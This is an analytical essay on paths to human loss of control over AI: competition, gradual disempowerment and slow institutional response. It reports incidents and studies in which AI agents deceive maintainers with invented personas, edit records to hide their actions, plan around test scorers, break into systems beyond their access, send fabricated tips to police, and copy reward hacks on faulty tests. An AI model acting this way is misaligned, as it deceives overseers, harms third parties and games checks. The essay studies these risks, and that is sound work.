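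Another case from 2026 comes closer to the third premise because the AI agent responded to human suspicion. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The institute's security alert still caught it.

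The Hugging Face incident does not support the fourth premise, because the agents had nothing like a decisive strategic advantage over OpenAI or Hugging Face. They ran on OpenAI's computers, where the company could stop them once it knew, and Hugging Face shut them out by cancelling their access.

### What experiments have shown

Experiments provide broader but less realistic evidence. The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. The review assessed whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

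| Property | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

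The overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence in favour, with serious limitations. This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The evidence on deception was the broadest, with seven assessments, but critics can still ask whether a model was pursuing a goal or following a pattern that the experimenters' prompt suggested. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The studies were also chosen partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

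The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so two of its verdicts already look dated. It rated autonomous replication as speculative, but its evidence predates Palisade's experiments, in which agents copied models from machine to machine. It rated situational awareness as weakly implausible, but the Hugging Face agents were copies of newer models. They knew they were taking a test, read about how it worked and planned around the scorer they expected. They were wrong about the scorer, so their awareness was far from complete.

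Better experiments may not settle the question, because nobody can responsibly give a dangerous system a real chance to escape. Accidents offer more realistic evidence, but only if investigators can reconstruct what happened. Wijk and colleagues could identify the agents' motive because the agents had written out their reasoning. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make such oversight possible were weakening.

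## Loss of control through competition and dependence

A takeover requires a system that seeks power, but people could also lose control without such a system, through a long series of ordinary decisions to use whatever works best. Cars displaced working horses in this way. Owners switched to cheaper transport, not out of hostility to horses, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than 80% between 1915 and 1960.

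### How a faster-growing type takes over

If several types of anything copy themselves at different rates, or earn and reinvest at different rates, the fastest comes to dominate whether or not anyone wants it to. The replicator equation describes this:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄).

Here x_i is type i's share of the total, f_i is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares. A type's share rises if it grows faster than the average and falls if it grows more slowly. The average rises as faster-growing types become more common, so a type that was gaining share can start to lose it.

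Suppose companies run by AI begin with 1% of an economy and grow 10 percentage points a year faster than companies run by people. With continuous growth, they reach half of the economy in about 46 years. If they grow 100 points faster, they take under five years. (The ratio of the AI-run share to the human-run share has to rise 99-fold, which takes ln 99, or about 4.6, divided by the difference in annual growth rates.) The capacity to run AI agents has recently been growing more than 100 points a year faster than the human workforce.

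Growing from half of the economy to 99% takes as long as reaching half did. If the companies run by people grow by 2% a year throughout, after 92 years they are over six times their original size but make up only 1% of the economy.

These figures assume that the difference in growth rates lasts, but slower companies often copy whatever makes the others fast. Copying may save these companies, but if they copy management by AI, their human managers are still replaced.

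### What selection might remove

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways people could lose the things they value if selection ran unchecked for a very long time. In the first, people make working copies of their minds on computers, and the copies begin to outsource their thinking, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. The more efficient copies outcompete those that insist on thinking for themselves. The resulting society could be far richer than today's but contain nobody who is conscious, so nobody would benefit from the wealth. In the second, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except work, because love, jokes and sport no longer help anyone to compete.

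Bostrom argued that people's present way of life may be a passing phase. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Average incomes have risen partly because people have few children and raise them slowly, so the economy can grow faster than the population. Minds that could copy themselves might double their numbers in days, and average income would then fall to around subsistence.

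Art and play might survive as signals of ability, as a peacock's tail signals health. Bostrom doubted this, since an auditor could check a worker's abilities using fewer resources.

Bostrom thought nobody could rule out either outcome, but he did not predict them. Both require competition to go unrestrained for a very long time, and the first also requires a way to copy minds, which does not exist. His distinction between two ways of being outcompeted is more useful for the near future. The losers may lose everything and die out, or they may keep all they own while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing, like the companies run by people in the example. Bostrom thought even the second would be a disaster, because people could have put the rest of the wealth to better use.

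Bostrom's remedy was to change the growth rates. In the example, a tax that cut the AI-run companies' annual growth by 10 percentage points would hold their share at 1%. But if only some countries imposed the tax, the companies elsewhere would grow as before. He therefore concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-maker, could control evolution. A singleton could also make mistakes that nobody outside it could correct.

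### Selection among AI systems

Bostrom's argument was mostly about future minds in general, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied similar reasoning to the AI that companies are building now. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others, three conditions Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. AI meets all three. Exact copies of a model don't vary, but developers create plenty of variation by adapting models to different jobs. They also reuse the methods and data behind the successful models and drop those that sell badly.

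Hendrycks expects competition to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will tend to earn more. Or suppose a company can easily switch off one system but depends on another for much of its daily work. When the company cuts its costs, it will probably switch off the first. Over time, the systems still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to switch off, even if none of them wants to survive.

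Companies also check an AI's work less when nothing goes wrong. If an AI has written successful advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, its owner may simply tell it to design the next campaign.

The word "selfish" is used very broadly here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, even includes among its several examples AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. Such a system may only be doing what its users asked. Hendrycks makes a good case that competition can spread traits that weaken human control, but a weaker case that it will produce a desire for power.

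### Who does the selecting?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue against Hendrycks that selfishness is the usual result of blind selection, whereas breeders can select for whatever they like. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, but it has produced meek and obedient animals because breeders get rid of dogs that bite. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated too. Developers decided what to change between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and what to release, so GPT-5 did not arise from competition in the wild.

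*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive or sycophantic. This is only partly reassuring, because a system that pleases its users does not necessarily serve them well. Hendrycks lists seeming useful without being useful among the traits that could spread.

Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines which systems reproduce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators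 cannot use this distinction until someone works out how to measure it.

The two sides disagree about how close the danger is. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that all of today's AI is still fully domesticated, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues object in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by outward behaviour alone. Boudry answers that breeders did this for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. But a dog cannot work out what the breeder is looking for and behave accordingly until the inspection is over, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did try to work out how their test was scored.

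### When competition forces the choice

A breeder with full control over every litter may still have little choice about what to breed. A family that wants a pet can ignore speed, but a kennel that lives off racing has to breed fast greyhounds, because kennels whose dogs keep losing go out of business.

The replicator equation then applies to companies instead of AI systems. Suppose that carefully checking AI's work lowers a company's annual growth rate by 20 percentage points, and that 1% of companies skip the checks. Those companies will make up half of the market in 23 years, even if no other company stops checking.

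Competition doesn't always reward the dangerous option. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation, where ruthless competition has not led to ever more dangerous aircraft. Crashes are public and frighten customers away, and safety rules apply to every airline. Hendrycks cites aviation to argue for regulating AI. He notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years under an agency that has to approve each new design, but adds that regulators learned many of their rules from fatal accidents.

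Competitors are forced to adopt a harmful variant if it earns more, if the harm comes late or falls on people other than the buyer, and if no common rule binds them. Such a rule is especially hard to arrange in a race between states. A system that makes a company slightly richer each year, and its staff slightly less able to manage without it, could meet all three conditions, while a chatbot that insults customers does not meet the first. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* expected in August 2026 that some institutions would end up with no people in them where agents are faster or cheaper.

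### Cheating that spreads by copying

Developers also have less control than breeders because AI agents can pick up behaviour from one another after release. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

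The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

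| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These results come from several experiments, but about 80% of the agents were copies of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents seem to have taken the label as permission to cheat. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read that sentence. Agents also saw a working method in the record, which may be why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

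Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were honest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. The spread therefore depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show how common it is.

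Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents still cheated, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, but in a study by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the agents started cheating on their own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared every successful solution in a library. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the solutions, and the trick spread through the library. Some agents were reluctant at first but took it up "in response to competitive pressure", while others protested. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did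 anyway*, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems within an hour and a half of starting.

We can learn little about society from Vaid's results. Cheating earned the agents no money and no extra copies of themselves, so the experiments measured imitation rather than the effect of different growth rates. Honest agents could not pass the test, whereas honest companies can usually stay in business. The experiments also had no employers, voters or courts, and they did not test whether people will come to depend on AI or could reverse that dependence.

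### Economy, state and culture

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through growing reliance on AI, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need human workers, soldiers and audiences. Strikes, boycotts and votes are more obvious ways for people to influence these systems. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because the need has never been absent.

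**The economy.** About 60% of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Shops sell coffee because people who like coffee have money, and most of them have it because somebody needed their work. If AI did the work for less, those wages would disappear, and businesses would increasingly serve whoever had money instead. People might not see this coming. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

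Unlike horses, people can own things. They could live on shares in AI companies or on government payments. Most people, however, do not own enough shares to live on. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. His example is English landowners, who had a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich for generations, however, so the example is better evidence for a loss of influence than for a loss of livelihood. Government payments would reach everyone, but they would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

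Even a dictator needs guards who obey and officials who turn up for work. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets its revenue from AI to one that gets it from oil and so has less need to attend to its citizens. If machines also did most of the work of the police and the army, there would be fewer people who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with a source of income besides taxes does not have to abandon democracy. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, and a government that relies on AI might need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them, write the laws and carry them out.

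Laws could reserve important decisions for people and limit what AI may own. But the more money these limits cost companies, the harder companies would try to get around them, and the economies of countries without them might grow faster. AI could also make the law so complicated that nobody could use it without AI.

**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that killed all its followers would die out with them. AI can now write about, recommend and respond to ideas, so they depend less on people to spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users shared these conversations widely, and the conversations ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because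 AI models could easily reproduce it.

Cultural changes also weaken the protection that voting offers, since AI could influence what voters believe. A government could regulate AI's influence on opinion, but this would give it more power over what citizens read and hear. Kulveit and colleagues think problems in one system can spread to the others in this way, much as tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes.

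### Could AI represent people?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could have AI delegates to argue for their interests. This is a promising answer to the problems of speed and complexity, because a person with a good delegate would not need to understand every law or contract. However, delegates would work best while people still had property, votes and legal rights to bargain with, since even an excellent negotiator gets little for a client who has nothing the other side needs. Delegates would also have to stay loyal while dealing with other agents that were breaking the rules, which most of the models in Vaid's experiments failed to do.

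*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection is fair, because mass unemployment would leave many companies short of customers, and angry voters might elect a government that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that people might fail to coordinate, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

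The outcome would depend on how early people acted. Strikes become less effective as AI becomes able to do more jobs, and they achieve nothing once employers need no workers. It could therefore become too late to act while people were still comfortable and saw no reason to strike. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but nobody knows what level of either would mean it was too late.

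## Why institutions may respond too late

People may be able to stop a process in principle but fail because governments and companies act too late. Writers on technological risk give five reasons to expect this. The process may move faster than any institution can respond. Its dangers may become clear only once it is hard to change. Too many people may be able to start it. Its results may be permanent, so nobody can learn from a mistake and try again. And rivals may each keep going for fear of losing the lead.

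### How long it took to notice

An institution has to detect a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Two incidents from 2026 show how long the early steps can take.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody dealt with it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

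In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

| | Medicare breach | False police tip |
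|---|---|---|
| From the incident to the company's discovery | At most 54 days | 72 days |
| From discovery to telling the victim | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

Neither victim had noticed anything. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that an Australian inquiry will examine why the country's security agencies missed the breach. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the Philadelphia website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Both incidents did little damage. The portal held overall health spending figures and no personal information, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the false tip and similar cases as minimal.

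Discovery took up almost 90% of the delay in Philadelphia, and other incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system, and Anthropic found out in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the case. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. People quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say the FBI already knew about the attack on Hugging Face by the time OpenAI noticed it. Yet Axios reports that OpenAI's staff had seen agents break out of their test environments as early as May.

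Institutions can respond too late when a company knows about an incident and does not disclose it. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Because employees already knew, better monitoring would not have shortened that delay, but a legal duty to report might have.

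Whether 83 days is too long depends on how fast the process grows. An automated industry that doubled every year would grow by 17% in that time, which would hardly matter. A replicator that doubled every four days could go from one copy to about 1.8 million. But neither incident involved anything that spread, and a company would presumably search harder if it saw damage growing, so these delays are better evidence about routine oversight than about how people would handle an emergency.

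### A century of change in a decade

An intelligence explosion would put pressure on every institution at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have taken 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

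The danger comes from uneven acceleration, because technology would advance faster while people still thought, argued and learned at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen in less time.

To argue that such a decade is likely, they start with the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the amount of AI work can grow about 25-fold a year. This makes little difference to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of the research. But if AI and people contributed equally and both trends continued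 for another year, the total would grow 13-fold.

Research effort can grow faster than progress, for the same reasons that limit an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics. For example, in January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and approval took another eleven months. Where trials and construction limit the speed of progress, institutions would have more time than the headline suggests.

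The European Union's AI Act took over three years to get from proposal to law. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, forcing legislators to add rules for a kind of model they had barely considered. If technology advanced ten times faster, a three-year legislative process would span 30 years of progress at today's pace. AI advisers could draft and analyse laws much faster, but elections, court cases and negotiations between governments would not speed up as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want some work to start before any intelligence explosion, particularly on agreements to share power, which countries would have less reason to sign once one of them was far ahead.

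### Steering before the effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads. By the time exhaust fumes and traffic were obvious problems, people had built their towns around driving.

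Institutions have less excuse for being ignorant of the dangers of replicators and superhuman intelligence than they had with cars. Turing, Drexler and the scientists concerned about mirror bacteria all gave warnings years before anyone could build what they feared.

Early warnings rarely contain enough detail for a good rule. Many people predicted that AI agents would cheat on tests, but as far as anyone knows, nobody predicted that hundreds of them would attack another company to study a scoring program. Early warnings can also be wrong about what people will want to build. If governments had banned molecular machines in 1986 because of gray goo, they would have given up the technology to prevent free-living replicators, which Drexler himself later thought there was no need to build.

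The other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing course late, is worse for replicators than for cars. A country that regrets its dependence on cars can still build railways, though slowly and at great expense. Once a replicator passes its point of no return, no available effort is enough to stop it, and its population may still look small at that point.

Collingridge advised people to stop relying on prediction and choose technologies they can correct cheaply after a mistake. For example, a hospital could use AI to read its scans but keep enough radiologists to manage without it. This is sensible but costs money every year, and institutions facing competition tend to drop such precautions. Collingridge's advice also doesn't help if the first serious mistake with a technology is permanent.

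### Many actors

Suppose that 20 laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous organism. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Every laboratory could truthfully describe itself as 95% safe. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, use the general formula

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT),

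where p is each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, n is the number of actors and T is the number of years. With 100 actors and a p of one in 100,000, the total risk takes about 105 years to reach 10%. If the technology gets cheaper and the number of actors doubles every two years, it takes only ten and a half.

The formula assumes that actors fail independently. If all 20 laboratories used the same faulty equipment, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one release could be as low as 5%. An early accident might also frighten the others into taking more care, if they survived it. But people who enter a field when it becomes cheap may be more careless than those who started it, which would make p rise with n.

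Governments can try to reduce the number of laboratories or the risk at each one. In the example, reducing the 20 laboratories to five cuts the chance of a release from 64% to 23%. Keeping all 20 but reducing the risk at each to a tenth cuts it to about 10%.

Bostrom's more general "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would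 cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them.

Nuclear weapons illustrate Bostrom's point. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial programme can make. Nobody knew a bomb would be this hard to build until physicists did the research. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, no government could have stopped everyone who wanted to destroy a city from building one.

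The hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns inventions that nobody has made. Our survival so far doesn't refute it, since one sufficiently bad invention would be enough. The record of attempted attacks is somewhat reassuring. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people and had money and trained scientists, but its 1993 anthrax attack killed no one. But if such groups fail mostly for lack of skill, an AI that supplies it would remove much of that protection.

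When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member most optimistic about it will act first. A larger group is therefore more likely to cause harm, even if all its members mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that 20 research groups could each release a gene drive that would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly deciding that the release is worthwhile. The chance that at least one group releases it is 97%. If the groups decided by majority vote instead, they would approve the release only about once in 14,000 times.

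Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If the drive were beneficial and each group had a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it, all 20 would approve it only 3% of the time. A vote avoids both errors, but only if the groups that lose accept the result. Voting helps less when all the groups have read the same misleading study, because they make the same mistake.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

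Safety rules often come from accidents, as many did in aviation. People can learn this way because a crash leaves the rest of aviation intact. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) points out that ordinary disaster response, such as recovery and compensation, is inadequate when there is little time to react and "no second chance". Replicators matter in this classification because they can turn a local failure into a global one, as when air travel carries a pathogen between continents.

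A company that has published a model's weights can take down its own copy, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers or make their owners install a safer version.

Publishing a model cannot be undone, but it does not always cause irreversible harm. The model may be too weak to do much damage, and defenders can use newer models to fix the flaws it would exploit. This defense works better against hacking than against a model that helps people make pathogens, because a software patch can reach millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes much longer to reach millions of people.

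If a decision is permanent, waiting can be worthwhile even when the odds look good. Suppose that publishing a model has a 90% chance of producing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 50. The average gain is 4, so publishing immediately looks better than never publishing. But if a year of tests would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay and testing cause a loss of 2, waiting brings an average gain of 7, because the company can publish the model only if it is harmless. The advantage disappears if the tests are uninformative or if somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

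Trial and error can still work if small failures come before large ones and resemble them. The incidents of 2026 were useful in this way. The Straits Times reports that after reviewing its own cases, Anthropic cut off internet access in all internal tests of Claude until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Mirror bacteria might give no such warning, because even a small release could be irreversible. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would also give no warning.

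Institutions can also fail to learn even when they have plenty of time. Avin and colleagues cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. Nuclear power was decades old, and its main dangers were well known. A faster regulator with the same conflict of interest might have done no better.

### Rivals who fear losing the lead

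Suppose two equally matched companies are racing to build superhuman intelligence, and each can be careful or rush. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that rushed has a 20% chance. Each company values its own safe victory at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. The table shows the race's average value to a company, depending on how it values a safe victory by its rival.

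| The company's choice | Rival's choice | If a rival's victory is worth 0 | If a rival's victory is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 49 | 88 |
| Rushes | Careful | 72 | 80 |
| Careful | Rushes | 10 | 67 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 40 | 72 |

If a company gains nothing when its rival wins, it does better by rushing, whether or not its rival rushes. So both rush and each get a payoff of 40, although each would have got 49 if both had been careful. Promises to be careful are useless because each company gains by breaking them. Only an outside authority that can impose real penalties can help.

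If a rival's victory is worth 80 to a company, the company rushes only if it expects the rival to rush. Inspections could then be enough, since each company mainly needs proof that the other is keeping its promise to be careful. How much rivals fear one another's victory matters as much as how dangerous the technology is, and that fear is probably greater between hostile states than between companies in the same city.

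In a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build AI and found that the risk of disaster rose with the number of teams. The risk could also rise when teams knew more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

The race may also be mostly imagined. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would get one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but the project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it on moral grounds.

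Companies have asked for a common rule that would free them from this choice. Fortune reported that in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other major AI firms urged the United Nations to regulate the technology they were developing. Ajeya Cotra told Axios that rules need to be "enforced uniformly and fairly". A company risks little by publicly asking for regulation, and large firms can often afford rules that would ruin smaller competitors. But companies that want to slow down and are afraid to do so alone would probably make the same request.

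Rivals have sometimes cooperated. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Missiles are large and easy to count, which made the agreement easier to verify. The ban on biological weapons, however, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. Training a leading AI model takes many chips in large data centres, so inspectors could probably find it, but a mirror-life laboratory would be much easier to hide.

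### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will soon change society faster than institutions can respond. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change.

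Factories' slow switch to electric motors is the classic example. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920. Owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which required new designs and a new generation of managers.

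Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital or an airline has to test a system, insure it and satisfy a regulator before letting it make important decisions, which gives people time to find faults. They also think people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting their access and monitoring what they do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, speed is much less of a problem, and trial and error will mostly work as it has before.

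This argument is strong for an industrial explosion or a slow loss of human influence, because both require people to buy, install and rely on machines, at least at first. It is much weaker for anything that spreads without being adopted, such as a computer worm or a mirror bacterium. OpenAI's agent, for example, got into an Australian government portal even though the government had not adopted it.

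The AI industry, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, has also adopted AI quickly. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code in little more than a year. An AI company can change its own tools without asking a regulator or rebuilding a factory, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent recursive self-improvement. It would delay the effects on everyone else, and that delay might leave enough time for a response.

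In a joint article in late 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if developers built and deployed strong artificial general intelligence in the near future. They doubt that this will happen soon.

### Hazards that people governed in time

Institutions have dealt with some hazards that move too fast for people to meet and decide what to do, by agreeing on an automatic response beforehand. After the crash of 1987, American stock exchanges adopted a rule that halts trading when prices fall too far. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown works the same way. Such systems can act within seconds, but somebody has to know in advance what to measure and at what level to act.

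In 2003, health workers stopped the first SARS epidemic within months of the global alert, without a vaccine, after it had infected about 8,000 people. They succeeded partly because patients usually became infectious only after they fell ill, so isolating the sick was enough. COVID-19 often spread before people had symptoms, and the same methods failed in most countries.

Governments also acted quickly on the ozone layer. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed to limit the responsible chemicals in 1987, before researchers had settled every question about the cause. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and companies could develop substitutes. Advanced AI chips also come from very few suppliers, but no known substitute for superhuman intelligence would satisfy a government trying to get it first.

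These cases show that a hazard's speed alone does not make it ungovernable. But in each case, people had a clear signal to act on and could identify the source.

### Emergency powers and surveillance

Fear of responding too late can lead people to accept measures that are themselves dangerous. Bostrom considered much stronger global governance and policing that could stop people before they act, as ways to protect a vulnerable world. The most extreme version was a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch for forbidden work. Bostrom discussed the dangers at length and did not claim that the world should build it now. He thought the strength of the case for such measures depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is.

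Even a very accurate surveillance system would flag many innocent people. If it watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 each year, that would be 80,000 people, probably far more than the number of real plotters. Its operators could also use it against political opponents, and it might drive some people to violence.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. The German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933 stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. The national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in 1979 was still in effect more than 45 years later. A government with worldwide surveillance and advanced AI might be even harder to remove, so this remedy could be irreversible too.

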